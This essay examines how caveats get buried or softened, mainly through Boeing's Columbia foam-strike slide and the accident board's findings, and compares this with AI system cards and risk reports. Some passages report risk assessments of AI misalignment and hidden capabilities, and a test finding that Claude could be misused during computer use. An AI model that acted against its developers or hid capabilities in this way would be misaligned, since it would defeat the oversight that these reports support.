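# Caveats in Risk Reports: The Columbia Debris Slides and AI System Cards

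## The foam strike, the engineers' briefing and the AI system card

A caveat is a statement that limits how far a reader can trust a conclusion. Reports on dangers nearly always include caveats, and a reader who misses an important one can come away with a false belief. A well-known example is a briefing by engineers at NASA, the US space agency, in January 2003, while the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit with a hole in its wing. The engineers put their most important uncertainty in the last line of a slide, managers decided that repairs could wait until after landing, and Columbia broke up on its way home. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now publish long documents about the dangers of their own models, and they often summarize their main conclusions in a word such as "low".

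### Columbia's last flight

Columbia lifted off from the Kennedy Space Center in Florida on the morning of 16 January 2003, carrying seven astronauts on a 16-day science mission, STS-107. At launch, a shuttle consisted of the winged orbiter that carried the crew, two solid-fuel boosters and a large external fuel tank coated in insulating foam. About 82 seconds into the flight, a piece of foam broke away near the point where the orbiter joined the tank and hit the leading edge of the left wing. The piece measured roughly 24 by 15 inches, according to the official inquiry's report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Because the foam was so light, it slowed sharply in the air while the shuttle kept its speed, so the wing struck it at about 545 miles per hour.

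Nobody saw the strike as it happened. A NASA group that checks launch footage reviewed the first video within two hours and noticed nothing unusual. The next day the group saw debris hit the wing, and sharper film confirmed it. No camera had a clear view of the point of impact, so the group's chairman asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, which the US military could have taken. Engineers made two more requests. Managers ended the effort on 22 January, and a day later Mission Control e-mailed Columbia's commander that there was "absolutely no concern for entry", meaning the return through the atmosphere.

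When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, superheated air, probably at more than 5,000 degrees Fahrenheit, flowed through the breach the foam had made and destroyed the left wing from the inside. The orbiter broke up over Texas 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, and all seven astronauts died.

The orbiter had more than one kind of heat shield, which matters for understanding what the engineers and managers thought during those 16 days. Its frame was aluminium, which melts at about 1,200 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA covered most of the hot surfaces with tiles that were nine-tenths air and one-tenth silica, the main ingredient of sand. The nose and the leading edges of the wings grew hotter, up to about 3,000 degrees, and were covered with panels of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC), a hard material made from layers of graphite cloth. Each wing had 22 of these panels, and the foam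 struck near the eighth.

Foam had damaged tiles on earlier flights and the shuttles had come home, so a hit on the tiles looked like a familiar problem. Small objects had also chipped the carbon panels over the years without going through one, but the designers had assumed that no debris would threaten the panels during launch. The board found that the original specification called for "essentially no impact resistance". During the flight, managers relied on a tile specialist, Calvin Schomburg, who thought that any tile damage would be a maintenance job after landing. In its chapter on these decisions, online as Spaceflight Now's *Initial Foam Strike Identification*, the board faults both Schomburg and the managers for failing to distinguish properly between tiles and carbon panels. As a result, reassurance about the tiles was taken as reassurance about the whole wing.

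### From the engineers to the managers

NASA and contractor engineers formed the Debris Assessment Team to analyse the strike after film showed the impact. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, chaired the team with Pam Madera of United Space Alliance, one of the shuttle programme's main contractors. Boeing engineers calculated the likely damage.

The team reported to the Mission Evaluation Room, a set of consoles where NASA and contractor staff gave the shuttle programme engineering advice during a flight. Its chief manager, Don McCormack, reported to the Mission Management Team, the senior managers who decided what to do about problems in flight. Linda Ham chaired that team. Programme rules required it to meet every day of a mission, but it met five times during Columbia's flight, according to Spaceflight Now.

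A finding about the wing therefore had to go through the Evaluation Room before it reached anyone who could act on it. The engineers presented their slides there on 24 January, and later that day the Room's manager gave the Mission Management Team a short spoken summary. The team classified the foam strike as a problem to deal with between flights.

Requests were supposed to go up the same chain, then from the Mission Management Team to the Flight Dynamics Officer, the controller who could formally ask the military for pictures. The Debris Assessment Team sent its request through NASA's engineering department instead. Partly for that reason, the managers thought the pictures were something the engineers wanted but didn't need, while the engineers considered them essential. Without pictures, the team had to rely on a mathematical model that Boeing had calibrated with far smaller pieces of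 debris. The team concluded that re-entry would most likely cause some local heat damage, and that it could not say definitively whether the structure would be damaged. Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information, later made one of the team's slides famous.

### From model cards to risk reports

AI developers began with the model card, a document much shorter than a NASA briefing. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every trained AI model come with one, explaining what the model is for, how well it performs under different conditions and for different groups of people, and what caveats apply. Many developers adopted the idea, but very unevenly. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) compared several cards in *AI System Disclosures* (2024). Meta, for instance, had listed the training data for its first LLaMA model source by source,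 but described the data for LLaMA 2 only as a new mix from public sources.

Meta introduced the term "system card" to a wider public in 2022. Its engineers argued that a product usually runs on many models at once, and that a card for any one of them leaves out most of what the product does. Their early example was the ranking of posts on Instagram. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) traces how the term's meaning has shifted since then. OpenAI used it for a document on its 2023 language model, GPT-4. The document described how more than fifty experts had probed the model for dangerous behaviour, what the company had done about the results, and how incomplete many of its tests were.

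The term "system card" now usually means a document that an AI developer publishes with a model, describing the model's abilities, the safety tests the developer ran and the safeguards it applied. These documents have no standard layout, and Google DeepMind calls its version a model card. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They counted 947 different section names and found information about usage under 97 of them.

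The system cards of 2026 are long and appear in quick succession. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issued one on 1 September, another on 22 September and a third in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), goes through the November card, covering topics from biological threats and cyberattacks to covert influence campaigns and the model's welfare.

A risk report has a wider scope than a system card. In it, a developer periodically argues that particular catastrophic risks from its models as a group are at a stated level. Anthropic tried out the form in its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), then published a full *Risk Report* (2026) in February 2026 and a second *Risk Report* (2026) in August. The August report is 186 pages long and covers three possible causes of catastrophe: a model could act against its developer's intentions in a high-stakes setting,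 which researchers call misalignment; AI could take over research and development; or someone could use AI to make chemical or biological weapons. On misalignment, Anthropic made eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, followed by a list of limitations and an overall assessment. The summary of findings begins on page 9, and the limitations of the misalignment argument begin on page 67.

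Readers of a system card may also need the risk report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low and refers to the August report for the reasons.

Both documents rely heavily on capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a weapon or speed up AI research. A developer compares the results with a threshold, a level of capability at which its own safety policy requires stronger safeguards or other action.

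Anthropic's policy on chemical and biological weapons, for example, sets two capability thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. A model at CB-2, the higher threshold, could do the work of the experts whose scarcity now holds back the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It released Fable 5.1, the version for general use, with the same biological safeguards as the previous model.

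A model is either above or below the CB-2 threshold, but the evidence comes in degrees. When Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5 three weeks later, it kept that model below CB-2 as well, partly because Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that had helped keep Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. How many such weaknesses are enough is a matter of judgment, and a reader who remembers only "below CB-2" won't know about the doubt behind that judgment.

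### Who reads a system card

NASA's engineers were briefing colleagues who knew the shuttle, whereas an AI developer publishes one system card for readers with very different knowledge and reasons for reading it. Samadi sees a persistent tension between writing a document the public can follow and making claims that depend on technical detail.

- Company decision-makers want to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, and so which safeguards it needs before release. They can often see more than the public can. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic removed some passages from the public version to prevent misuse or protect commercial secrets, but let its technical staff read them.
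- Regulators look for claims that they can check and compare between companies. The NTIA complained that, with every developer choosing its own format, an outsider struggles to tell a company that is hiding something from one that does not know.
- Customers want to learn a model's limits and the conditions under which they can rely on it. For hospitals and schools, Mamirov and colleagues add the need to see what has changed from one version to the next. Customers also get a sales text. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with feats of engineering and physics, soon moves on to speed and price, and has a section on safety further down.
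- Outside researchers ask whether the tests support the conclusion. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had access to unpublished material when it wrote METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February rating of that risk as very low.
- Journalists need a finding that they can quote and explain in a few lines.
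- Investors want to know how fast a company is advancing and what might go wrong. On the day of the August risk report, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) told them that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and that the company had become less certain about the risks.

Few of these people will read 186 pages, and those who do may pick out different things. Most news coverage of the August risk report led with the change in the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) treated the disclosure in its headline, which came from the report's fourth section, as the most serious. A security blogger's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) focused on the rating for automated research. That rating was still "low", but the evidence for it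 was weaker than before, because models now scored so high on Anthropic's best tests of this kind that the tests were no longer informative.

Selective reading can also make a risk look larger. In February 2026, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) took its headline from a finding about how Claude behaved in certain tests of computer use. The assessment as a whole rated the risk from models acting largely on their own as low but not negligible. Both the headline and the rating were accurate, but a reader who saw only one of them could have come away with the wrong belief about the risk.

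## The Boeing slide, line by line

The slide that Edward Tufte made famous is the sixth of thirteen that Boeing engineers prepared a week into Columbia's flight. The set, *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003), is dated 23 January and assesses how much damage the foam could have done and whether the shuttle could still land safely. The Debris Assessment Team used Boeing's slides to brief the Mission Evaluation Room on the morning of 24 January.

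Slide 6 is hard to understand without slide 5, where the engineers reported results from Crater, Boeing's model for estimating tile damage, under a title that ended "Show Significant Tile Damage". They compared the predicted depth of damage with the thickness of the tile for nine combinations of tile type and position on the wing. In six of the nine, the predicted damage was deeper than the tile was thick. At one position, Crater predicted damage 4.7 inches deep in a tile less than 3 inches thick. Taken at face value, that meant the aluminium under the tile would be exposed during re-entry.

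The engineers also gave reasons to doubt the results. Crater's designers had made it conservative because so much was unknown, and it predicted damage under test conditions that had caused none. Slide 6 was meant to supply the evidence for discounting the alarming numbers.

### The text and its layout

The slide has a title followed by ten lines. SOFI stands for spray-on foam insulation, the foam on the external tank. The table below shortens the two longest lines and otherwise keeps the engineers' wording, including its mistakes.

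| Level and mark | Text |
|---|---|
| 1, title | "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration" |
| 2, large bullet | Engineers reviewed "existing SOFI on tile test data used to create Crater" and "STS-87 Southwest Research data" |
| 3, dash | "Crater overpredicted penetration of tile coating significantly" |
| 4, diamond | "Initial penetration to described by normal velocity" |
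| 5, small bullet | "Varies with volume/mass of projectile (e.g., 200ft/sec for 3cu. In)" |
| 4, diamond | "Significant energy is required for the softer SOFI particle" to get through "the relatively hard tile coating" |
| 5, small bullet | "Test results do show that it is possible at sufficient mass and velocity" |
| 4, diamond | "Conversely, once tile is penetrated SOFI can cause significant damage" |
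| 5, small bullet | "Minor variations in total energy (above penetration level) can cause significant tile damage" |
| 3, dash | "Flight condition is significantly outside of test database" |
| 4, diamond | "Volume of ramp is 1920cu in vs 3 cu in for test" |

In *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint*, Tufte (2003) counted six levels of hierarchy for eleven simple sentences. The sixth level is the parentheses inside some of the small-bullet lines. A line's position, indent, bullet style, bullet size and type size all signal its importance. These signals all mark the title as most important and the comparison of 1,920 cubic inches with 3 as a detail.

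### From the title to the last line

Engineers call a model conservative if it errs on the safe side by predicting more damage than will occur. The slide's title was intended to mean that Crater had predicted deeper foam penetration into tiles than tests showed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that the title refers to the choice of test models, not to the damage they predicted. A manager who had just seen a table of holes deeper than the tiles could easily take the title to mean that the real damage to the wing was smaller than the estimate, so there was less to worry about.

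The large bullet cites the foam tests used to build Crater and Southwest Research data connected with STS-87, an earlier flight that had returned with a damaged heat shield. It omits the number of tests and the size of the foam pieces, which an engineer would want to know. A manager learns only that someone has checked the model against two sources. The copy of the slide in the board's report misprints STS-87 as STS-107, Columbia's own flight, as if someone had tested the foam from that launch. The misprint may be part of the reason Tufte wrote that the sentence "does not seem to make sense".

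The statement that Crater "overpredicted" penetration supports the slide's title, and it was true for the tests in question. An engineer would add that those tests used small pieces of foam, but the slide doesn't mention this until the last line, so a manager is left with the impression that Crater overpredicts penetration in general.

The line on "normal velocity" is missing a word, probably "is" or "be". Normal velocity is the part of an object's velocity that points straight into the surface it hits. Foam streaming back along the underside of a wing hits at a shallow angle, so most of its speed carries it along the tile and only a little drives it in. If the foam travels at speed *v* and hits at angle *θ* to the surface, its normal velocity is *v* sin *θ*. In the engineers' main case for Columbia, 720 feet per second at 10 degrees, that is about 125 feet per second.

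The next line gives the normal velocity at which foam breaks through the coating as 200 feet per second for a piece of 3 cubic inches. A reader who worked out the foam's normal velocity, 125 feet per second, and compared only those two numbers would conclude that the coating had held. The engineers wrote that the threshold "varies with volume/mass" but left out that larger pieces break through at lower speeds. On slide 7, Parker and colleagues put the threshold at 542 feet per second for a piece of 0.11 cubic inches, 208 for one of 3 cubic inches, and 33 for the piece that hit Columbia. The last figure was an estimate, since nobody had tested a piece that size. If it was right, the foam struck the tiles at nearly four times the speed needed to break through. The engineers also tried doubling the threshold, and the foam still exceeded it.

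The number that mattered was on the next slide, in a table with no comment beside it. Tufte found that 12 of the 14 slides with quantitative data in the three presentations Boeing's engineers made on the foam strike had no accompanying analysis.

The next two lines deal with energy. Foam is soft and the coating is hard, so breaking through takes "significant energy", but "it is possible at sufficient mass and velocity". An engineer would ask whether Columbia's piece had enough of both. At the density the engineers assumed, it weighed about 2.7 pounds, while a test piece of 3 cubic inches would weigh less than a tenth of an ounce. A manager would more likely read the line as admitting a remote possibility, included for completeness. The word "it" makes this reading easier because the sentence never names the danger to the shuttle. Grammatically, "it" refers to penetrating the coating, but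 the board took it to mean damage to the protective tiles.

From the word "Conversely" on, the slide contradicts its own title. Once foam is through the coating, it can do a lot of harm, and a little extra energy can make the harm much worse. An engineer would read this as a threshold effect, in which little happens up to a certain point and the damage then grows steeply. The figures on slide 7 show how steeply. The engineers started from their estimate of the strike on STS-50, a flight that had landed with a gouge half an inch deep in its tiles. They calculated that 10 per cent more speed would deepen the damage from 0.53 inches to 0.75, and that 2 degrees more of angle would take it to 1.6. For Columbia they got 3.37 inches, which is more than the thickness of any tile on slide 5. Slide 6 gives no depths, and its line about sudden, severe damage begins with the words "minor variations".

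The last two lines contain the caveat. "Flight condition" means the strike on Columbia, the "test database" is the collection of tests behind the whole slide, and the "ramp" is the foam. An engineer who thinks about these lines will see that they undermine the title, because Crater overpredicted damage from tiny pieces but may not do so for a huge one. A manager would have to know what a ramp is, divide 1,920 by 3 to get 640, and apply the result to the title, all without any prompt from the slide.

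### What Tufte said and what the board said

Tufte posted his analysis of the slide on his website on 18 March 2003, while the accident board was still at work. He wanted it to reach the public discussion and the investigation quickly (Tufte 2003, *New edition of "The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint"*), and most of it ended up in the board's report that August.

Tufte's main complaint is about the title, which he calls "an exercise in misdirection" that the text below slowly undoes. He also objects to the reasoning behind it. The engineers treated a disagreement between their model and some thin data as a safety margin, but Tufte says it showed only that the two disagreed. He proposes the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models". "Irrelevance" goes a little far, since the tests did show that bigger pieces need less speed to break through, which was relevant and alarming.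 But a manager reading his title would have learned not to rely on the comfort the tests seemed to offer, which was the most important point.

Tufte then turns to the words "significant" and "significantly", which occur five times on the slide, never in the statistical sense of a result unlikely to be due to chance. Crater overpredicted significantly, foam needs significant energy, foam can do significant damage (twice), and the flight was significantly outside the tests. By Tufte's account, the meanings range from a detectable effect in a largely irrelevant test, through "an amount of damage so that everyone dies", to a 640-fold difference in size. The repetition matters because a reader who has met the word four times in ordinary uses has no reason to stop at the fifth, where it means that the tests don't apply.

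He also notes that the engineers wrote cubic inches three ways: "3cu. In", "1920cu in" and "3 cu in". The inconsistency suggests haste, but it probably misled no one, since the figures in the last line are legible.

The board gave the slide a page of its report, under the heading "Engineering by Viewgraphs" (a viewgraph is a slide for an overhead projector). It reprinted the slide with Tufte's notes around it and credited him with the alternative title and the points about the confusing title and the loose use of "significant". It added that later analysis put the foam at 400 times the size of the test pieces, not 640. It perhaps made too much of the untidy units, arguing that a misplaced decimal point or a mistaken unit can easily lead to errors in aerospace engineering.

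The board's argument is broader than Tufte's reading of one slide. The board said that engineers inevitably lose information when they condense an analysis to fit a slide, and that the position and wording of what remains can misrepresent its importance. More explanation is lost as the finding moves up from analysts to senior managers. The board therefore found it "easy to understand" how a senior manager could read the slide without realizing that lives were at stake. It did not say on this page that a particular manager had read the slide and missed this, and whether the slide changed the decision is a separate question. The board also complained that NASA officials had repeatedly given its investigators slides like this one in place of technical reports.

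In another part of its report, which Tufte quotes, the board came closer to claiming that the slide's format had an effect. It wrote that the headings, the arrangement and the size of the bullets "served to highlight what management already believed".

In the board's copy of his essay, Tufte explains the word "it" as damage to the tiles, "which caused the destruction of the Columbia". In the September edition, he explains it as damage to the left wing instead. The later wording is right, because the fatal hole was in a carbon panel on the wing's leading edge. The famous slide is only about tiles, so even a perfect version would have left out the part of the wing that failed. The engineers discussed the carbon panels on slide 8, which has had much less attention.

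### Burying and softening

Slide 6 has two different problems, burying and softening. Burying a caveat means putting it where the intended reader is unlikely to see it or connect it with the conclusion. Softening a finding means wording it so that it sounds smaller or more settled than the evidence shows.

The engineers buried the last line but did not soften it. "1920cu in vs 3 cu in" is exact, and it would have been an effective warning in the title. The line above it is both buried and soft, because "significantly outside" is a mild way to describe a factor of 640. "It is possible at sufficient mass and velocity" is soft too, since by the engineers' own estimate the foam had enough of both. The engineers also softened the title of slide 7, which calls the STS-50 strike "(Potentially) Similar" and concludes that "Damage is Possible", although the table underneath lists about ten times as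 much energy directed into the tile for the strike on Columbia.

Whether a caveat is buried depends on the reader. A Crater specialist might go straight to the bottom of slide 6 and find nothing on it hidden. Softening is a matter of how the wording compares with the evidence, so anyone who has the evidence can check for it. Neither term implies that the author meant to mislead.

Omission means leaving a caveat out altogether. The Debris Assessment Team did this as well. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight*, the team discussed adding a slide to support its request for pictures of the wing, then dropped the idea. The caveat about the carbon panels is harder to classify. On slide 2, Parker and colleagues wrote "No SOFI on RCC test data available", meaning that they had no tests of foam hitting carbon panels. On slide 13, the summary, they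 wrote that damage to the panels would be limited to the coating because foam is soft, and did not mention the missing tests. This is burying for a reader with all thirteen slides, because the caveat is eleven slides away from the conclusion it limits, but it is omission for a reader who received only the summary slide. An author who expects people to read only the summary should therefore judge the summary by itself.

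Lying means asserting something one believes to be false in order to deceive. The title of slide 6 is not a lie, because Crater really had overpredicted in the tests. Slide 8 comes closer to lying. The engineers' only tests of carbon panels used ice. From these they calculated that ice hitting at an angle of 20 degrees would dig 0.28 inches into a panel, and the panels were 0.233 inches thick. They then wrote that the maximum reported angle, 21 degrees, was "not an problem". They reasoned that foam would do less harm because it is softer than ice, though the board reports that some engineers were uncomfortable with this step. If they believed what they wrote, they were not lying, but they did soften the finding by presenting a guess about foam as a settled fact.

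An author can also deceive without lying, by choosing a true title and hoping that readers stop there. Boeing's engineers seem not to have done this, though Tufte's word "misdirection" might suggest it. The board found that the team stressed its uncertainties when it briefed the Mission Evaluation Room, including the one about the size of the foam, which it would have been unlikely to do if it wanted to hide the slide's last line.

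Honest uncertainty means saying that one does not know as plainly as one would report a result. Vague wording is sometimes the most honest choice because the evidence itself is vague, which makes it hard to tell from softening. But an author who knows a precise fact and reports it vaguely is softening, even if the vague version sounds modest. On slide 13 the engineers summarized all of slide 6 as "wide variation in impact response". This is less comforting than "conservatism", but the engineers knew something much more definite, which was that every test piece had been hundreds of times too small. "Wide variation" suggests results scattered around the case of interest, when there were no results anywhere near it.

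The same summary slide shows that the engineers could attach a caveat properly. Its final conclusion puts the condition before the reassurance. Safe return was indicated "contingent on" a still-unfinished heat analysis of what would happen if several tiles were lost. By contrast, the slide does not mention the size of the test pieces.

### The slide as a paragraph

The engineers could have put the content of slide 6 like this:

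> We do not know how badly the foam damaged Columbia's tiles, because the piece that hit the wing was about 640 times larger than the pieces in our tests (1,920 cubic inches against 3). Crater predicted deeper damage from the small pieces than we found, but we cannot assume that it also overestimates the damage from a piece this size. Larger pieces break through the tile coating at lower speeds, and we estimate that this one was going fast enough. Once foam breaks through, a small increase in energy causes much more damage. We need pictures of the wing to judge whether it can survive re-entry.

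Most of the improvement comes from "because", which connects the size of the foam to the main conclusion, and "but", which connects it to Crater's good record, so a reader cannot take in the reassurance without the caveat. It also helps that the reader no longer has to do the division, and that "larger pieces break through at lower speeds" has replaced "varies". Without "significant", the writer has to say what was large and compared with what. Tidier units and the change from bullets to prose contribute less. The revision also restores the request for pictures, which the team had left out of slide 6.

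On Tufte's website, an advertising writer named David Glover tried something similar in a comment on Tufte (2003), in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*. He proposed a slide with three bullet points: the tests used small pieces of foam, Columbia's piece was 10 to 20 times larger, and "We don't know how much damage this could cause." He then added a second slide recommending a look at the wing by spy satellite or spacewalk. Glover's version keeps the bullets and is easy to understand, but its figure for the size of the foam is far too low, which would have made the problem look much smaller than it was.

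Both rewrites also benefit from hindsight. They leave open a question that the engineers thought they had more or less answered, since the team concluded that its analysis, though limited, showed no threat to the flight. Someone who believed that on 23 January would not have begun with "We do not know". But the engineers could have kept their opinion and still written an honest title using only what was already on the slide: "Crater overestimates damage from 3-cubic-inch pieces of foam; the piece that hit Columbia was 1,920."

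## How much the slide format mattered

Critics of PowerPoint now routinely cite the Boeing slide, which the engineers made with that program. *Missing the Point* (Harris, 2004), an article in *Government Executive*, called the slide "pivotal" in the failure of NASA's executives to see that Columbia was in danger. That judgment combines three claims that need different evidence. There is strong evidence that the engineers wrote a bad slide, mixed evidence that slide software tends to produce bad writing, and weak evidence that the slide influenced the decision not to look at the wing.

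### A bad slide or a bad conclusion

Hardly anyone defends the slide itself, even among people who think Tufte is wrong about PowerPoint. Don Norman is one of the five critics in Atkinson's *Five Experts Dispute Edward Tufte on PowerPoint*, yet in his own essay, *In Defense of PowerPoint*, he calls the slide "very bad" and "almost incomprehensible".

Norman disagrees with Tufte about how to improve slides. Tufte compares slides with pages of textbooks and wants them to carry more information. Norman wants them to carry less, because people can't study a dense slide while someone is talking, and he would put the details in a handout. Norman's advice suits NASA's briefing, where the engineers talked through Boeing's slides in a room so full that people stood along the hallway, while Tufte's suits the copies that went round as e-mail attachments. But slide 6 had room for the numbers that mattered,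 and its main problem was that it failed to connect them with the title, rather than the amount of text.

Norman's more serious objection is that the engineers' mistake was in their conclusion. They analysed the strike, decided that it had probably not done much harm, and put the size of the test pieces in small type because they thought it unimportant. Presenters should emphasize what they think matters, he argues, so the slide "reflected their conclusion". He even takes the last line as a sign of honesty, since the engineers could have left it out. (Norman discloses that Microsoft was one of his clients, though he had no relationship with the PowerPoint team.)

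The record supports much of this. The Debris Assessment Team concluded that its analysis showed no "safety-of-flight issue", NASA's term for a problem that endangers the vehicle or its crew. The team discounted Crater's results partly because Crater had a record of overpredicting and, according to Spaceflight Now, also because it ignored the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. The engineers assumed that this layer would stop the foam, but they had no theory or experiments to show that it would stop such a large piece. Better wording would have exposed that assumption to other people, but the analysis would still have depended on it.

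Norman leaves out the engineers' request for pictures, which every member of the team had supported. On 22 January Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair, e-mailed his managers that without better images all the analyses under way would "retain significant uncertainties". The team's position was that it had found no danger but could not be confident without seeing the wing. Slide 6 conveyed the reassurance much better than the doubt, so it reflected only part of the team's conclusion.

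### The slide and the decision about pictures

Tufte made a causal claim in the notes that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board printed beside the slide. He wrote that Boeing's engineers had created their three reports for high-level officials who were deciding whether to investigate the threat further, and that the officials "were satisfied" that Columbia was not in danger and made no attempt to examine the threat. This suggests that the officials read the reports and then decided, but the dates for slide 6 don't fit that order.

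| Date (2003) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 January | Before any analysis has started, shuttle managers share their belief that the strike poses no safety issue |
| 21 January | Linda Ham tells the Mission Management Team that there is not much anyone can do about damage during the flight |
| 22 January | NASA cancels its request for military pictures within 90 minutes of making it |
| 23 January | Date on the set of slides that includes slide 6 |
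| 24 January, 7 a.m. | Engineers brief the Mission Evaluation Room with the slides |
| 24 January, 8 a.m. | Don McCormack, the Room's manager, summarizes the briefing aloud for the Mission Management Team |
| 29 January | A senior NASA official accepts a new offer of military pictures, but only at low priority; nobody takes any |

The managers cancelled the request for pictures the day before the date on slide 6, so their reasons did not come from that slide. According to Spaceflight Now, Ham asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and they all said no. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, which wanted them. She also worried that turning the shuttle to expose its left wing would interrupt the science experiments. Managers doubted that the pictures would be sharp enough, although nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know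 what the military's cameras could do. They also thought nothing could be done about any damage the pictures revealed, but the board found that they had never studied the question.

A manager at United Space Alliance then told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". The engineers could not show one, because they needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage was. The board described this as a reversal of the usual burden of proof, since the engineers had to prove that the flight was unsafe rather than that it was safe.

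McCormack did not show the engineers' charts to the Mission Management Team, and nobody there asked a technical question or requested a written paper. Earlier in the meeting, Phil Engelauf of the flight director's office had reported telling the crew that there were no concerns about the strike. Some managers may have read the slides as e-mail attachments, but by then the decision about the pictures had been made at least a day earlier.

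The slide could still have had an effect through McCormack, who did attend the briefing. In a passage that Tufte quotes on his website, the board wrote that the engineers had reported their Crater analysis as incomplete and uncertain, but that the Mission Evaluation Room manager "perceived the Boeing analysis as rigorous and quantitative". A confident title above technical bullet points could have helped create that impression, but so could the tables of numbers on the other slides or the engineers' statement that they had found no safety issue. McCormack also heard the engineers stress the uncertainties aloud, which could have offset the slide's effect. The board's account is not enough to separate these influences.

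On 29 January William Readdy, NASA's associate administrator for space flight, discussed the new offer of pictures with a colleague from the safety office. Readdy accepted it on a "not-to-interfere" basis because the Mission Management Team had concluded that there was no safety-of-flight issue. This is the best evidence that the briefing mattered, since a more worrying summary on 24 January might have led Readdy to give the pictures a higher priority. But it is evidence about the whole briefing, including the engineers' conclusion, which was the most reassuring part.

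That conclusion also spread without slides. Rocha was probably the most worried member of the team. After the request was cancelled, he had drafted but never sent an e-mail calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible". On 26 January he telephoned two Boeing analysts, who said they were confident in their work, and he became more comfortable with the assessment. The next day an engineering manager asked Rocha and several colleagues whether they agreed that there was no safety-of-flight issue. They all said yes, although most of the manager's own structural engineers still wanted pictures.

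Other people kept worrying after they received the slides. On 27 January, Bob Daugherty, a landing-gear specialist at NASA's Langley Research Center, received briefing slides, e-mails and film of the strike. He thought that nobody had properly explored what would happen if heat got in through the landing-gear door and flattened two tyres, so he arranged simulated landings after working hours. But neither he nor his colleagues considered that Columbia might break up on the way down. That a specialist noticed a danger in his own field but missed the larger one is roughly what one would expect if people were reassured about the wing by the analysis itself and not just by its layout.

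Even a clear version of slide 6 would have reached the Mission Management Team only through McCormack's summary, two days after the managers had refused the pictures, and alongside the engineers' own opinion that the flight was not in danger. Engineers who attended the briefing told the board that management had focused on the answer and paid less attention to the uncertainties behind it. Still, a better title might have helped a little. McCormack could have repeated "Our tests used pieces of foam hundreds of times smaller" in a few seconds, and hearing it might have prompted Ham to ask why the engineers were confident.

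The Columbia Accident Investigation Board named two major causes of the accident, one technical and one organizational, and did not blame it on a slide. Its chapter on the organization describes overconfidence after earlier flights had survived foam strikes, a safety staff that depended on the shuttle programme for money, and meetings at which people felt under pressure to keep quiet. The board added slides as one more example, calling NASA's habit of using them instead of technical papers "an illustration" of poor technical communication.

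William Drenttel's *Edward Tufte* (Design Observer, 2003) also argues against Tufte that PowerPoint was probably not a major contributor. In his view, many people at NASA and Boeing had recognized the danger, and the agency's culture led managers to ignore them. This makes the engineers sound more alarmed than they were by the end of the flight, but it rightly emphasizes the culture over the slides. Drenttel also quotes Tufte from a magazine interview: "It's not that PowerPoint brought the Columbia down". Tufte's complaint there was that the slides had broken the argument into tiny fragments, a much more modest claim than Harris's "pivotal". When Tufte posted Harris's article on his own site, he corrected a detail about who had requested the slides from NASA but left "pivotal" unchanged.

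### Whether PowerPoint makes people write badly

Tufte argues that PowerPoint is "inherently defective" for serious work. He bases this on several thousand slides, five case studies and comparisons with other ways of presenting information. When readers of his website replied that a tool is only as good as its user, he answered that some tools are better than others. If the users were at fault, he argued, nearly every PowerPoint user would have to be a "lightweight", while almost no one who used something else would be.

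Another explanation is that people use slides for different jobs and under different conditions. Joe Shreve, who was researching the slide for a class at NASA's Johnson Space Center, wrote on Tufte's site that he had often seen presentations thrown together in a few hours because a boss wanted an update by the end of the day. Boeing's engineers were also working quickly. The Mission Evaluation Room had asked for their results by 24 January, and the analysts in Houston were, for the first time, running Crater for a mission without supervision from the more experienced group in California. The engineers might have written a poor memo under the same conditions.

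Karl Keller, a communications consultant, argued in another comment that the slide's vague pronouns and failures of logic would have been just as bad in a Word document. He is clearly right about the pronouns, since an unexplained "it" is obscure in any format. The logic is a harder case, because someone who writes a paragraph usually has to connect one sentence to the next, and may notice in doing so that the size of the foam undermines the claim about Crater. Bullet points let a writer put those two facts on separate lines without deciding how they are related. This is the most convincing part of Tufte's thesis, but the format only makes the omission easy and doesn't force it. On slide 13, Boeing's engineers stated such a connection in a single bullet point, which made the safe return "contingent on" an unfinished analysis.

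Ralph Roe, who headed NASA's new Engineering and Safety Center after the accident, told Harris that writing findings out in long form adds rigour and leads to a better product. He thought the executives would have been more likely to understand the engineers' points if they had seen them described in detail. Roe was one of the managers who had said on 22 January that pictures were not needed. His opinion is therefore informed, but blaming the presentation also puts less blame on the people who received it.

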